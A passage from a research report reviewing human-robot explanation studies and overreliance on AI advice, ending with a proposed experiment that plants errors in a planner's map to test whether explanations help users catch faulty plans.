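The accuracy result is less informative than it seems, because the right answer after a complete explanation was always "optimal", and a player who believed whatever the robot implied would have scored perfectly. The plan patches are a better test. On five maps they showed only that the plan would work, and a careful player would notice that a better route still seemed possible. Players mostly judged these maps correctly too, which suggests that they were reasoning about the map.

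The analysis also covers only players who asked for an explanation. Players did not ask in about 40 percent of the cases where the plan looked worse than an alternative on their map. Sreedharan and colleagues excluded these cases because the players might have had a different map in mind from the one on screen. This is a reasonable way to test the theory, but it leaves out people who accept a puzzling plan without asking about it. The study also had no group that judged the same plans without access to explanations, so it cannot show how much the explanations helped.

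The robot in the game was never wrong about the map. The game had a penalty for approving an impossible plan, but every plan the robot proposed was possible. Participants' growing trust in the robot was therefore justified, and the study could not show whether the same explanations would make people trust a robot that was mistaken.

The 2021 journal version by Sreedharan and colleagues reports only the same two studies. It also mentions experiments with variants of model reconciliation in warehouse, logistics and travel-planning settings.

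### Scoring an explanation by the listener's route

Another approach is to judge an explanation by what the listener does next. *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (Zhou, Besch and colleagues, 2026) used 24 maps of a dungeon with a hidden treasure. In the first of four preregistered experiments, 50 people who could see a whole map wrote 1,200 explanations to guide a partner who could see only the area nearby.

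A program then scored each message with a simulated listener:

1. A language model turns the message into guidance about which moves to make and which places to head for.
2. A planning program follows this guidance with a limited view of the map.
3. If the guidance is unusable or keeps leading to dead ends, the program asks the language model to interpret the message again.
4. After several attempts, the message receives the score

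U = −α × R − β × L + γ × S.

Here R is the average number of reinterpretations per attempt, L is the length of the shortest successful route, and S is the share of attempts that reach the treasure. The weights α, β and γ are not negative. If every attempt fails, L is the maximum number of steps allowed.

For each map, the researchers picked a message with a high, a medium and a low score. The other three experiments tested these 72 messages on people:

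| Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Rate how helpful the messages are | Ratings rose by about 18 points from one quality level to the next |
| 50 | Find the treasure without a message | Baseline for comparison |
| 150 | Find the treasure with a message | Routes were 7.7 steps shorter than the baseline, and 3.7 steps shorter for each higher quality level |

The score predicted the ratings much better than message length did. Better messages received higher ratings on all the maps, but their effect on route length varied from map to map, which ratings alone would not have shown.

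The simulated listener also differed from human judges. It often failed to follow 15 messages that people rated highly, and these tended to be long, with exact numbers of steps. It did well with 19 others that people rated lower, mostly short messages that referred to landmarks. A robot that chose messages to suit the simulation might therefore sound unhelpful to a person.

These messages explained how to reach a place, but the commander wants to know why the robot chose a route. To test that kind of explanation, the score would have to measure the commander's decision, such as whether to approve the plan or send the robot another way.

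The people who wrote the messages always had a correct map, so this work did not test a mistaken planner either. Scoring by actions could expose such a planner, but only if the listener acts in the real building, where following a wrong map leads into a wall. If a robot tested its explanation in its own faulty model, the simulated listener would drive through the collapsed corridor and arrive safely.

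### A robot with a broken camera

*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) comes closer to testing a mistaken planner. Participants searched a simulated town with a robot that scouted each building and declared it safe or dangerous. They then chose whether to spend time putting on protective gear. Entering a dangerous building without the gear was fatal, and the mission failed or had to restart.

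One version of the robot was always right. Another had a broken camera and sometimes called a building safe when there were gunmen inside. Some participants heard only the robot's verdict. Others also heard how confident it was, or what each of its sensors had detected. The researchers analyzed data from 140 people, 68 of whom worked with the faulty robot. Their average results were:

| Measure | Verdict only | With confidence | With sensor readings |
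|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |
| Decisions that followed the robot | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Trust in its ability (out of 7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Felt they understood its decisions (out of 7) | 3.66 | 5.51 | 5.71 |

The robot was wrong about one time in six, so someone who always followed its advice would have been right about 83 percent of the time. People who heard only the verdict did worse than that, presumably because they rejected some good advice. With explanations, people were right more than 83 percent of the time, so they must have rejected at least some of the bad advice.

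The explanations helped because they contained clues to the errors. When the camera missed a gunman, the microphone might still pick up a hostile conversation, which lowered the robot's confidence. A planner with an undetected gap in its model may have no such conflicting evidence. The robot with the outdated map would report high confidence that the corridor is clear. Participants also found out after each decision whether the robot had been right, so they could learn when to doubt it, whereas a commander often gets no feedback until it is too late.

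The measures also gave conflicting results in this experiment. People who heard the confidence figures felt that they understood the robot's decisions, and they made good decisions themselves, but they could not say what needed repair because the figures did not show that the camera was broken. With either kind of explanation, people trusted the faulty robot almost as much as others trusted the one that never made a mistake.

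Trust ratings may also partly reflect people's satisfaction with their own results. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) reanalyzed two experiments with this kind of robot. The robot's advice followed a fixed script, so differences in success between people with the same robot came from their own choices. Even so, people who chose well rated the robot more favorably. In one experiment, making ten percentage points more correct decisions was associated with rating the robot's benevolence about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale.

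Higher trust is also not always desirable. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a firefighting game in which a robot declined to help them immediately. Trust fell at first whether or not the robot gave a reason, but recovered better over time if it did. This recovery is good if the robot was right to refuse, but dangerous if its model was wrong.

### Explanations and wrong advice

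*Show me the evidence* (2026) defines overreliance as including the acceptance of a system's incorrect output. Most experiments on overreliance involve advice about single decisions rather than plans, but they address the main worry about a mistaken planner, which is that users will accept its incorrect plans.

In a preregistered experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured how people responded to right and wrong AI advice separately. Explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. People overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment found no evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

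Such explanations can still improve overall results. If the advice were right nine times out of ten, users at these rates would decide correctly 66.9 percent of the time without explanations and 70.9 percent with them. The improvement would come entirely from users following good advice more often. Reporting only the total would wrongly make the explanations look like a safeguard against errors.

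Other findings suggest that an explanation's content matters. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier experiments showing that explanations can make people accept both correct and incorrect advice more often, while sources can help them reject a language model's wrong answers. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced overreliance only if they made checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study in which longer explanations made people more confident in AI answers but no better at spotting the wrong ones.

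*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025) reports studies in which people directed a simulated self-driving car through a city with roadblocks. About 30 percent of the time, an assistant recommended the opposite of the best direction. In the first study, with 30 people, participants accepted wrong advice less often when it was explained in words than when it was explained with pictures that had highlighted regions. In the second, with 60 people, one version of the assistant chose the format each person liked best, and another also considered the person's mistakes. People gave the first version more positive feedback while driving, but they also accepted more wrong advice from it.

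Satisfaction and detection clearly diverged here. However, every participant received explanations, so the studies do not show whether explanations were better than none. The researchers had also trained participants to recognize flawed explanations by irrelevant details, such as a mention of the weather. An explanation from a planner with a wrong map would not contain such a signal.

In one of two studies that involved whole plans, *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to accept or reject plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. Half of the language model's plans were wrong. People judged an average of 1.76 out of 2 plans correctly with explanations, compared with 1.52 without. The explanations stated whether the plan was wrong, yet people who saw them still misjudged about one plan in eight. A planner that has not detected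 its error cannot give this kind of explanation.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 248 people worked with language-model agents on everyday tasks such as booking flights. Letting participants edit the plans helped fix some errors but did not make their trust match the quality of the results. The researchers suspect that plausible but wrong plans misled participants. A plan from a faulty planning model would often be plausible in the same way, because every step follows correctly from the model.

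None of these experiments combined a planner that had not detected its error, a model-reconciliation explanation, and a comparison group that received no explanation. The studies of visual and conversational formats used correct systems, and the assistive robot's accuracy tests had no independent users.

### A proposal: planting errors in the planner's model

This report proposes a test in which researchers would put known errors into a planner's model, let the planner compute and explain its plans as usual, and compare how many faulty plans users catch with and without the explanations. Users would need some independent evidence of each error, because otherwise they could catch it only by luck.

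In a simulated rescue, the plans could be of four kinds:

| Kind of plan | What the planner has wrong | What the user can check | What the planner explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the explanation | It thinks the south corridor is open | A camera picture of the collapse | The south corridor is clear |
| Error outside the explanation | It thinks a door on the detour works | A camera picture of the jammed door | Rubble blocks the shorter route, which is true |
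| Error about an action | It thinks it can drive with its arm out | The robot's manual | Moving does not need a tucked arm |
| No error | Nothing | An old map that is wrong | A passage has opened, which is true |

Explanations would probably help users catch the first kind of error, because they draw attention to a false statement that the user can check. They might make the error about the jammed door harder to catch, because the true statement about the rubble removes the user's reason to object. If the researchers reported only an average across both kinds of error, these two effects could cancel out.

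Participants would be assigned at random to one of four groups:

- The first sees only the plan.
- The second also reads a description of its steps, about as long as an explanation, to check whether extra reading time alone makes a difference.
- The third receives a minimally complete explanation.
- The fourth receives the same explanation with the source and age of each fact, such as "from a laser scan 40 minutes ago".

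Everyone in the last two groups would see the explanation without having to ask, so that the results include people who would not have requested one.

Participants could approve a plan, reject it or ask the robot to check a particular fact. Without the third option, people may have to guess. In five experiments, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that access to AI advice nearly eliminated that answer, even though the advice was usually wrong. Participants who did not approve a plan would also say what they thought was wrong with it, since someone might reject the route through the jammed door only because they dislike detours, without having caught the error.

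Counting the errors caught is not enough, because a user who rejected every plan would catch them all. The researchers would also have to count the sound plans that people reject. A standard measure of how well people tell the two apart is

d′ = z(share of faulty plans rejected) − z(share of sound plans rejected),

where z converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal distribution. A value of zero means that people reject both kinds equally often. The invented results below show why this matters. The last column assumes that one plan in ten is faulty.

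| Group | Faulty plans rejected | Sound plans rejected | d′ | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 60.0% |
| Explanation that only persuades | 37% | 20% | 0.51 | 75.7% |
| Explanation that informs | 75% | 20% | 1.52 | 79.5% |

The persuasive explanation considerably raises the number of correct decisions, but only because people become more willing to accept plans. They are no better at telling good plans from bad ones, and they catch far fewer errors. In a rescue, where one faulty plan can lead to the loss of a robot or a life, the harm from missed errors could outweigh the benefit.

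The test would need more people than the rescue game had. Each group would have to judge about 170 faulty plans to give the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 65 percent in the share of errors caught, at the usual 5 percent significance level. If each person judged four plans, each group would need at least 43 people, and probably more, because one person's answers tend to be similar. Comparing the groups on each kind of error separately would require about 170 faulty plans per group for each kind.

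Participants should learn which plans were faulty only at the end. If they found out after each one, as they did with the broken camera, they might learn to distrust a certain type of plan, and the test would no longer measure how well they judge an explanation the first time they hear it.
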